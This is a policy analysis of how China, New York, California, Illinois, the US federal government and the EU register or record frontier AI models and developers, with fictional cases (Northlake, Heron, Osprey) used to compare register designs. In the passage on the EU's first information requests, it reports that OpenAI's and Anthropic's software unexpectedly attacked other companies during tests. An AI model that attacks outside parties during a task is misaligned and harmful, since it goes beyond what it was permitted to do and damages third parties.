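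The first part of *企业AI备案了吗？*, a legal analysis from Mondaq dated August 2026, explains which products need only to register and which have to file. A company that writes its own prompts for a filed model, connects it to a database or arranges it in a workflow normally needs only to register. It has to file if it trains or restructures the model so much that it controls what is in effect a separate one, or if it runs an open-source model that nobody has filed. There is no numerical limit on fine-tuning like the EU's one-third test, so officials have to judge whether the weights and abilities have changed substantially and who controls the result. A tool that only a company's own employees use needs neither.

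Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, gives examples from late 2025. Mercedes-Benz built its in-car assistant on a ByteDance model already on file, and Volvo did the same for an assistant that answers questions about buying and maintaining its cars. Siemens filed a model of its own. The guide also reports that some lawyers think a service for a fixed group of business customers is not public, while others think any standard product open to new business customers may be public.

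By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings with the national office and 955 registrations with local ones. The earlier figures below for 2024 come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), those for April 2026 from the Mondaq analysis, and those for August from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el* (2026).

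| Date | National filings | Local registrations | Local share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 26% |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | 37% |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 | 38% |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 40% |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 43% |

In September and October, local offices handled 224 of the 357 new entries, or 63%. If that continues, local registrations will soon outnumber national filings. ABC Color points out that these figures are not counts of models or companies, since one model can support many registered products and one company can have several entries.

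### What the 5,822 algorithm entries represent

Pi and colleagues analysed a much larger set of records, the lists of algorithms that the CAC had published by November 2025, and found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and technical support for generative AI another 20%. Tencent had the most entries (33), followed by ByteDance (23) and Baidu (19), while DeepSeek had two.

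Most of the 5,822 records come from the algorithm track, which is not limited to frontier models. A face-swapping app and a leading language model each get one entry, and a model can appear twice if its owner both serves the public and supplies other companies. At about the same time, the large-model track had fewer than 750 filings, many of them for specialised services such as CivilGPT, which engineers at Tongji University built for their own discipline. The public records don't include compute or test results, so nobody could use them to identify the frontier models.

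Some of the 76% of organisations with only one entry may belong to very large groups, although Pi and colleagues take the figure as a sign that most participants are small. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, by the research firm Trivium China, credits Alibaba with 66 entries, twice as many as Tencent has in the Pi study. Trivium most likely added up subsidiaries that Pi and colleagues counted separately.

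Outsiders need some effort to find patterns like these. The CAC publishes each batch of entries as a Word file that lists each algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its purpose and the filing number. It does not publish the self-assessments or technical details. Pi and colleagues found no public website for searching the entries, so they had to download and compile the files.

### What the provincial tier adds

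Provincial offices take some work off the national office. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering a full review only for high-risk models. Local registration has since removed hundreds of simpler cases from the national queue. Local officials can also help applicants directly. Companies "universally" consult their provincial office informally before applying, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, although no rule requires it. Beijing's office gives companies one-to-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

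Some provincial offices have much more experience with filings than others. Qian found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang accounted for over 80% of generative AI entries. Beijing alone had more than 200 filed models and 147 registered applications in January 2026, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). If the other 26 provincial-level regions of the mainland shared the remaining fifth of the entries at the end of 2025, they averaged about nine each in more than two years, which gave their offices little chance to learn how to test a model.

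App stores make the filing system harder to avoid. Pi and colleagues report that some have removed apps that did not comply and now require a filing number before listing a new one. If developers can't reach customers without a number, the regulator does not have to find every unregistered app itself. Services must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, and Apple's Chinese licensing records for the iPhone 15 Pro and later iPhones now include the filing numbers of the AI models on the phone. A filing number shows that an application succeeded, but not how carefully officials tested the model.

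The CAC and its local offices also pursue unregistered services. In 2025 Shanghai's office directed 15 large platforms to remove unfiled AI products and other prohibited material, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A national campaign that began in April 2026 made missing filings and registrations one of its first priorities. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, but that total also covers many other violations.

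Local governments also pay companies to register. Nanshan, a district of Shenzhen, offered up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for each registered algorithm. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward for a model filing from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and Qian found that dozens of cities pay at least half a million yuan. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens. That threshold is low, since McKernon and colleagues knew of a training set 1,600 times larger in 2024. The payments fit a wider pattern that Cheng (2025) describes, in which local governments use money rather than commands to align AI firms with national aims.

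The subsidies give companies a reason to submit their models, which the UK's register of government algorithms does not, but they also inflate the number of entries. Qian suspects that some entries are "geographic arbitrage", with companies applying wherever the reward is highest. Local governments also cite the number of models as a sign of innovation, which gives them a motive to be lenient. The national review limits this problem for filings, because a district can reward a company for getting a filing number but cannot issue one. Local registrations have no such safeguard, although the rewards that Pi and colleagues and Qian describe are mostly for filings.

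### Are some provinces stricter than others?

It is unclear whether all provincial offices test models themselves. Some of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said the offices ran their own tests, while others said they just forwarded documents to the national office. Bit Wise suggested that practice might vary by province but called this speculation. The Guangzhou guide shows that Guangdong's office is supposed to test models, but not how hard its tests are or what happens in other provinces.

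The number of entries doesn't show which offices are more lenient, because rich provinces have more AI companies. Shorter filing times in Beijing could mean better guidance or easier tests. A useful comparison would need the number of applications each office turned back, but regulators publish only the successes. Seeing how two offices treated the same model would be even better. Large groups do file in more than one place. Alibaba's language model Tongyi Qianwen has a Zhejiang number, and its image generator Tongyi Wanxiang has a Shanghai one. Companies of that size could probably choose a lenient office if they knew of one, but there is no evidence that Alibaba did.

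It is equally unclear how closely officials at either level check what they receive. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. They worked from public documents, so they could not observe the checks or establish whether the regulators had enough staff and expertise.

Police inspections in 2026 gave some grounds for this doubt. The cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security had local police examine AI models and services that were already filed or registered. More than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the sources, labelling or use of their training data, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). Over 200 services had not met the compulsory national requirements for grading and protecting their computer systems. The bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It also found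 that many companies had launched products without registering them because they believed the underlying model's filing was enough.

Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that over 60% of inspected companies had compliance problems with their AI training data, but it gives no breakdown by province. The police may have picked companies they already suspected, so the figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole register. In one case, a leading model developer had left the qualifications and training of its data labellers entirely to an outside supplier and knew nothing about either. Every applicant for a filing must submit labelling rules, but a reviewer cannot tell from the rules whether anyone follows them.

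## What must developers register in the United States and the European Union?

In the European Union, developers must notify the European Commission of their most powerful models. In the United States, New York will register the largest developers, but not their models, from January 2027. The US federal government has a category of "covered frontier models", but developers take part voluntarily and officials have kept the criteria secret. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to obtain a filing number for a model before launching it, as China does.

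### New York's register of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires only "large frontier developers" to register. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, so a company based elsewhere may have to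 register too.

The registration rules are in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement must give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
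- its main address and the address of each office in New York
- its owners (a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5%, or did so in the preceding five years, while one with a publicly traded parent need only list owners of 50% or more)
- three contacts for official inquiries.

Nothing on this list identifies a model. The office that runs the scheme can prescribe the form and ask for more information, so it could request model names, but the law does not require it to.

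Registration in New York has the legal force of a licence but involves no judgement of a model's safety, as in the 2023 proposal by Hadfield and colleagues. The rule also applies to models still in development, so a company could not avoid registering by keeping its model for internal use, which is possible in China.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the frontier model changes ownership or the information in the statement changes materially. Releasing a new model does not count as a material change if the statement contains nothing about models. Northlake, the fictional developer of Heron, could register in January 2027 and release three more generations of models without having to renew its statement until January 2029.

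The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The list must omit their contact details, but the law does not specify whether it will include their owners.

After notice and a hearing, a developer that does not file or does not correct false information faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue for a "large" developer. A company might also try to exploit a drafting slip, because the duty to file applies to developers of a "frontier model" but the penalty is for operating a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define.

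The attorney general may be able to seek larger penalties for a missing disclosure statement. If a large developer fails to "publish or transmit" a document required by the act, she can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement seems to fit that description, and section 1428 allows for other penalties besides its own. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* treats the daily penalty and the attorney general's penalties as distinct but does not settle whether a missing statement could incur both. A spokesperson declined to give details when reporters asked how the state would act against a company that failed to register, according to The Paypers, a payments news site.

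The register belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a new unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Paypers names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. DIGIT is still very small. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that Hochul announced its first full-time employee only in September, although other department staff were already working on the law.

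### What New York learns about models

The state gets information about the models themselves from other documents. A frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report on its website when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

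The developer largely decides when a modified model needs a new report. Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it makes that decision. New York has no equivalent of the 20% step that McKernon and colleagues proposed, so Northlake could choose a strict test or a loose one. But Northlake would have to follow the test it published, because the attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework.

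DIGIT also receives risk summaries and incident reports, which are exempt from the state's public-records law. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review, unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2028 DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised totals.

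Anyone could compile a list of released models from developers' websites. Listing the models that companies use only internally would be much harder, even for DIGIT, because the quarterly summaries must describe risks but need not name every model.

A developer that sold very little the previous year will not have to register, even if it has raised billions of dollars from investors and trained a larger model than Heron. It would still have to produce a basic transparency report and incident reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, which is based on research and development spending, would cover such a company.

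The final law also defines frontier models more narrowly than the first version did. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an earlier rule that covered smaller models if their developer had spent at least $5 million distilling them from a frontier model. The final definition mentions only training compute, so a company that made only distilled models like Heron Mini would probably not have to register, however capable the models were.

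### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as the New York law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports that the two states require as identical. However, California does not require developers to register, and it gives them 15 days to report a critical incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance, as The Paypers reports.

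A developer that already complies with Californian law therefore needs little more than a short form and a fee to join New York's register. The register gives officials a list of companies whose publications they can check. Without it, an official who finds no transparency report from a company has to work out whether the company broke the law or was never covered by it. A register cannot show whether the reports are true, a problem that Illinois' audits address.

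### The federal category of "covered frontier models"

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the NSA is an intelligence agency, unlike the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body that might have had the job.

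A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. These partners would use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure.

All of this is voluntary, so a developer that never contacts the government breaks no rule in the order. The order also rules out using its provisions on frontier models to create a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for new models. The NSA may end up with a list of covered models, but the order does not require officials to keep a register or publish one.

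Because the test measures capability directly, Heron Mini would qualify if it were good enough at hacking, whatever its training had cost. But the order deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model would not qualify for being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

The secrecy of the criteria has drawn more criticism. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review dangerous models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. But she argues that developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will want to review the resulting model. Officials could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, while keeping the tests secret. US export controls have long worked similarly. Companies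 can look up the encryption key length or hardware performance that brings a product under the rules, but not how the government assesses products.

That seems a reasonable compromise. A detailed public test might help a developer keep a model's measured score just below the threshold, but a published list of capabilities would reveal much less. If neither is published, a developer has to ask the NSA, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials treat similar models alike.

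De Mooy also asks what happens when the 30 days end, who chooses the trusted partners and how a developer could appeal. About 100 organisations had early access by August, but the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. She wants developers to be free to release a model when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and give their reasons. She also wants the government to publish yearly figures on the number of reviews, their length and their results.

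It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. In the two months after the order, according to De Mooy, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. Export control is a separate legal power, so the shutdown does not turn the June order into a licensing scheme, but it does give other developers a strong reason to cooperate. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, October 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, though the order does not make unapproved release illegal.

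An official said in August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. By mid-October the government had still not published it. Conner found it unclear which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments.

The administration has since added a second voluntary scheme. On 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the six companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, as reported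 in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These promises cover how the companies manage their models and do not include a common record of which models exist.

### Could federal law replace the state rules?

The Trump administration opposes separate state AI laws. In December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq. The order does not repeal state laws, and New York has continued to prepare for January.

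Congress could go further by passing a law that overrides state laws. One bill on frontier models, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests. De Mooy reports that it uses a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same as New York's. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about reports of serious incidents. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

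New York law allows DIGIT to let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's, if the federal standard is at least as strict and the developers send DIGIT copies of their reports. The June order sets no such standard, and the provision would not replace the state's register.

### Notifying the European Commission

The EU records models rather than developers, and only models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of that part of the AI Act as amended up to July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission when a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. The developer must do so within two weeks after the model meets that condition or after learning that it will. Because developers usually plan the computing for a large training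 run in advance, the two weeks may begin before the training does.

The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. A developer can also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the category.

The Commission can designate a model that nobody has notified, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel, using criteria that go beyond training compute. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must offer new reasons. On a page about AI agents, the Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive factors, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

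This power partly makes up for the weakness of the compute threshold. The Commission could designate Heron Mini if it proved dangerous, whereas New York's definition has no such option. But someone has to notice the model first, and a developer has no duty to report a capable model that it believes does not meet the condition.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. This would be the closest thing to a public register of frontier models in Europe or the United States. It is unclear whether the list exists yet. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to guidelines, but not to a list. The article sets no deadline for publication and does not specify what the list should contain besides the models.

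Even an up-to-date list might omit some older models. The duty to notify began on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025).

Until the Commission publishes a list, outsiders cannot check whether a developer has notified the Commission of a model. A hospital that wanted to buy access to Heron would have to trust Northlake's claim that it had done so. Publishing only the names of models and developers would solve this. The exception for confidential information would matter mainly when a developer notified the Commission of a model before announcing it publicly.

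### The first requests for information

Since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for failings such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, about as much as New York's daily penalty would total after more than 800 years.

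On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, including model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The cash.ch headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had admitted that their software unexpectedly attacked other companies during tests.

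The other requests concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that they went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to cash.ch, "more than 30" was the total for all the requests. By either account, the Commission sent more than 30 requests within a month of gaining these powers.

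The Commission identified these companies although the EU has no register of ordinary general-purpose models. Most of them presumably sell or publish their models openly, so they are easy to find. A developer that crossed the systemic-risk threshold without announcing it would be harder to find, and the number of requests does not show how many developers the Commission missed.

When the Commission requests information, it must specify the information it wants, the legal basis, the purpose and the deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. The Commission can therefore obtain far more information about a model than the notification contains, but only if it knows which developer to ask.

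### The database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also provides for an EU database of high-risk AI systems, which is easy to confuse with the list of models. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who can get a loan. Even a simple program with no connection to a frontier model can belong in the database. Heron would not belong there merely for being powerful, but if a recruitment company used Heron to build a tool for ranking applicants, the tool would be the high-risk system.

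According to Help Net Security, the AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to the act, postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The database will probably contain little before then. The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over models, so for more than a year officials will be able to enforce the rules on Heron but not most of the rules on a hiring tool that uses it.

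### Where the rules overlap

Suppose Northlake had revenues of $2 billion last year and sells access to Heron in New York, California, Illinois and the EU. Heron's training compute of 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP is twice the American threshold and twenty times the European one. Northlake must notify the Commission about Heron and register itself with DIGIT. It can publish the same transparency report for New York and California, but must arrange an audit for Illinois. It may also ask the NSA whether Heron is a covered frontier model.

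Kestrel, Northlake's smaller model, took 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is five times the European threshold, so Northlake must notify the Commission, but it is too little for Kestrel to count as a frontier model in New York or California. If Northlake had built only Kestrel, it would not have to register in New York.

The rules also differ for companies that modify someone else's model. If another firm retrained Heron with 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP, it would probably have to notify the Commission under the EU's one-third test. It would not need to register in New York, which counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model.

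If Heron were involved in a serious incident, Northlake might have to report it to the EU immediately, to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. The definitions of an incident differ, so Northlake's lawyers would have to check each one. States could reduce the duplication by sharing the reports they receive. DIGIT may already pass incident reports to other government bodies, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states.

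Registration forms are a small burden for a large developer. Officials have a bigger problem, because each authority holds a different part of the record. The Commission should know that Heron exists and how much compute went into it. DIGIT will know who owns Northlake and whom to call in an emergency. The NSA may know how well Heron can hack, if Northlake chose to take part. None of them is required to combine this information, and the public may see only that Northlake has registered in New York.

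| Regime | What the authority records | What triggers it | Who keeps the record | What the public can see | Penalty for not filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP and group revenue above $500 million | DIGIT | A list of developers, but not of models | $1,000 a day, and possibly up to $1 million for a first violation in a case brought by the attorney general |
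| California, SB 53, and Illinois, SB 315 | No register. Both states require safety frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois adds audits | No duty to register | Nobody | Safety frameworks that developers publish | None for failing to register |
| US federal order of June 2026 | Models whose developers volunteer | A classified threshold for cyber capabilities | The NSA and other agencies, with no formal register | No criteria or list had been released by mid-October 2026 | None |
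| EU, models with systemic risk | The model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | European Commission | The act requires a list of models, but it is unclear whether one exists | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | The AI system | Use in a sensitive area such as hiring or credit | European Commission | Most entries | Fines under the AI Act once the rules apply |

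## Should there be one register or several accredited ones?

A registry's designers must decide who makes the entries, who sets the classification and who holds the data. A government can centralise some of these functions and delegate others, though debates about "one register or several" often treat them as a single choice. In China, provincial offices register products built on filed models, while the national regulator decides which products need a full filing. A government could also let private registrars make the entries while keeping the confidential files itself.

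Classification has the most legal effect. Under a single classification, one authority applies the same categories and criteria to every model. If several offices use their own categories, two similar models can be classified differently, and their developers will have different duties. Storing the records in several places does less harm, provided that officials can obtain a record when they need it. It also improves security, because a thief who broke into one store would not get every company's secrets.

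| Design | Who makes entries | Who sets the classification | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government register | A government office | The same office | The same office |
| A root authority with accredited sub-registries | The sub-registries | The root authority sets it and the sub-registries apply it | The sub-registries, under common rules on access |
| National registers with mutual recognition | Each country's register | Each government, above an agreed minimum | Each country's register |
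| Independent registers with a shared index | Whoever runs each register | Each register, if it has classes at all | Each register (the index holds only links) |

### One model under four designs

Suppose Northlake, based in the fictional country of Arden, trains an open-weight model called Osprey, which anyone can download. Cloudmere, a company in Belmar, runs Osprey on its own machines and sells access to it. In Corvia, a small firm called Tern fine-tunes Osprey on virology research and publishes the result as Osprey Bio. Osprey Bio would greatly help someone making a biological weapon, while Osprey would help only a little, so a good register would put Osprey Bio in a high-hazard class and Osprey in a general one.

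Arden could run a government register, but its officials would have no power over Tern and might never hear of Osprey Bio. One register could cover all three companies only if the three countries shared it through a joint office, much as EU members rely on the European Commission to record models with systemic risk. Under this arrangement, Northlake files Osprey with the joint office, which puts it in the general class. Cloudmere only has to check that Osprey is registered. When Tern files Osprey Bio, officials who have already read Osprey's test results compare the two models and put Osprey Bio in the high-hazard class. Only the joint office can correct or remove an entry. If it wrongly puts Osprey Bio in the general class, the mistake applies in all three countries.

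The three governments could instead set up a root authority that accredits one registrar in each country. Arden's registrar enters Osprey and puts it in the general class under the common criteria. Cloudmere tells Belmar's registrar that it hosts Osprey, and the registrar links this to the existing entry. Tern files with Corvia's registrar, which must classify a model trained on virology and may never have assessed one before. Each registrar can correct or remove its own entries, and the root authority can overrule any of them. The root authority could also keep the high-hazard decisions. Registrars would then handle routine entries and pass the difficult ones up, as China's provincial offices do.

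Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own register and accepts the others' entries. Arden registers Osprey in its general class, so Cloudmere can host it in Belmar without a new filing. Corvia registers Osprey Bio. If Corvian law classifies models only by the compute a developer adds, Osprey Bio goes into the general class, because Tern's fine-tuning used hardly any. Belmar tests for biological knowledge and would class it as high-hazard. Belmar's officials can forbid Cloudmere to host Osprey Bio, but they cannot correct or remove Corvia's entry.

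In the loosest design, anyone can run a register, and a shared index lets people search them all. Northlake lists Osprey with an industry association, Cloudmere puts it in a catalogue of hosted models, and Tern enters Osprey Bio in a register run by volunteers. The association classifies Osprey as low-risk, the catalogue has no risk classes, and the volunteers let Tern choose its own label. Each operator can correct or delete its own entries. The operator of the index can remove a link but not the entry behind it, and no official is responsible for reconciling the three entries.

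Removing an entry affects an open-weight model less than a closed one. Northlake controls Heron's weights, so suspending Heron's registration could quickly stop its lawful use, but people who have downloaded Osprey, an open-weight model, can keep running it. Whether there is one register or several, officials should mark a withdrawn open-weight model as suspended and keep its entry, because hosting companies will need the entry to recognise the copies they must stop running.

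### The case for a government register

McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the register with as little outsourcing as possible. They expect AI regulation to expand greatly, and they think officials who handle the entries would build skills and computer systems that later rules will need. If a contractor did the work, it would gain the expertise instead. They also want the people who monitor AI to work closely with those who write AI policy.

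Their other concern is conflicts of interest. They cite two cases in which governments relied too much on private judgement: the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and Boeing's part in certifying its own aircraft. But they accept that private bodies can be quicker and cheaper, because such bodies already have the expertise and can spread their costs.

Experience so far gives mixed support to the argument about expertise. Officials learn only if there are enough of them and they handle enough cases. New York's office is still very small, and China's less busy provinces have handled few entries. A single national office would handle every case, which is a good reason to have one register but a weaker reason to staff it with civil servants, since a single private registrar would do the same. But a government that changed contractors would lose much of what the previous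 contractor had learned.

The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests a compromise in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026). Federal officials would examine each covered developer from the start. Accredited private verifiers might assist them later, but the government would remain the backstop and only it could impose binding consequences. The proposal concerns safety examinations, but a register could divide the work in the same way. A private registrar could collect and check the forms, and only an official could suspend a model.

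McKernon and colleagues recommend national registers, as the 2023 proposal did. A city or state can act sooner and fit a register to local law, but they doubt that it could restrict businesses to registered models and fine developers that do not comply. An international register would have a wider scope, but many governments would have to agree on it first. They also want governments to make long-term plans to coordinate standards and share information across borders.

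New York has since written penalties for large developers into law, but it does not require a developer's customers to check anything, so it has not tested that more ambitious part of the scheme.

### The case for delegation

A specialist registrar might classify Osprey Bio better than a general office could. If a root authority accredited one sub-registry for biological models and another for cybersecurity, each could hire people who understood the dangers in its field. This is a good argument for delegating assessments, but a weaker one for delegating entries, because checking that Tern has filled in a form doesn't require a virologist. A government office could also ask specialists for advice and still make the decision itself.

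Private bodies may also work faster. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that competition among them will encourage experiments, such as using AI to write new tests or monitor compliance. Again, the benefit is mostly in testing. Developers would gain little from competing registrars with different forms, and officials would no longer be able to compare entries.

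If customers' software had to check a model's registration at every use, as Hadfield suggests, and the only register went offline, all those customers might have to stop work. Delegating registration to several bodies could protect against this, but a government can also prevent it by keeping copies of the public entries in several places, without delegating any decisions.

Political control is a more serious concern. An official with the sole power to suspend models could use it to punish a developer or favour its rival, and the US government has already shut down Anthropic's models once under export-control law. An independent registrar might resist improper pressure, although a root authority could still influence it by threatening to withdraw its accreditation. A duty to give reasons and a right of appeal to a court would protect developers better, and lawmakers can provide both without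 delegating the register.

The best argument for delegation is that a private registrar can work in several countries at once. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes a similar arrangement for private regulators, which several governments could approve without agreeing on common technical standards. If Arden, Belmar and Corvia all accredited the same registrar, Northlake could file once. Each government could still decide which classes of model to allow.

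### How far mutual recognition could go

Mutual recognition is another way to avoid repeated filings. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) describes agreements under which an AI system certified in one region could operate in another if it met shared minimum requirements for safety and ethics. Governments would have to agree on criteria for assessing risk and could standardise the documents that accompany a model.

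Recognising a registration should be easier than recognising a certificate. Belmar can accept Arden's record of who developed Osprey without trusting Arden's opinion of its safety, but accepting Corvia's classification of Osprey Bio would mean relying on Corvian officials' judgement.

Existing laws provide little common ground for countries to recognise each other's registers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that rules for general-purpose AI cover similar subjects but differ in almost everything else. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU had binding, cross-sector AI law in all four areas studied. Japan and Kenya had policies in all four areas but no binding law. A country with strict rules would have little reason to treat an entry in a voluntary register as equal to one in its own.

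Governments have some institutions to build on. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists indicators of a country's ability to cooperate and enforce rules across borders. One is whether the country has a cooperation agreement on AI with a foreign government. Another is whether its national accreditation body has signed a mutual recognition arrangement of the International Accreditation Forum or the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, whose members accept results from bodies that other members have accredited. Membership suggests that a country accredits bodies competently, but it does not settle how to classify Osprey Bio.

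Governments need one another's information most when they monitor hosting. If Cloudmere serves Corvian customers from machines in Belmar, neither country's officials can easily see the whole business. *Beyond Training* (2026), which deals with governing models while people are using them, describes this kind of monitoring as uniquely suited to cooperation between governments. It also suggests that governments could share certification authorities and recognise each other's cryptographic attestations. These digitally signed statements might confirm, for example, that Cloudmere is running the registered version of Osprey.

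A worldwide root authority would require much more agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to help harmonise national rules. The agency would develop safeguard standards, monitor and inspect frontier AI, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. Such an agency could also accredit national registers.

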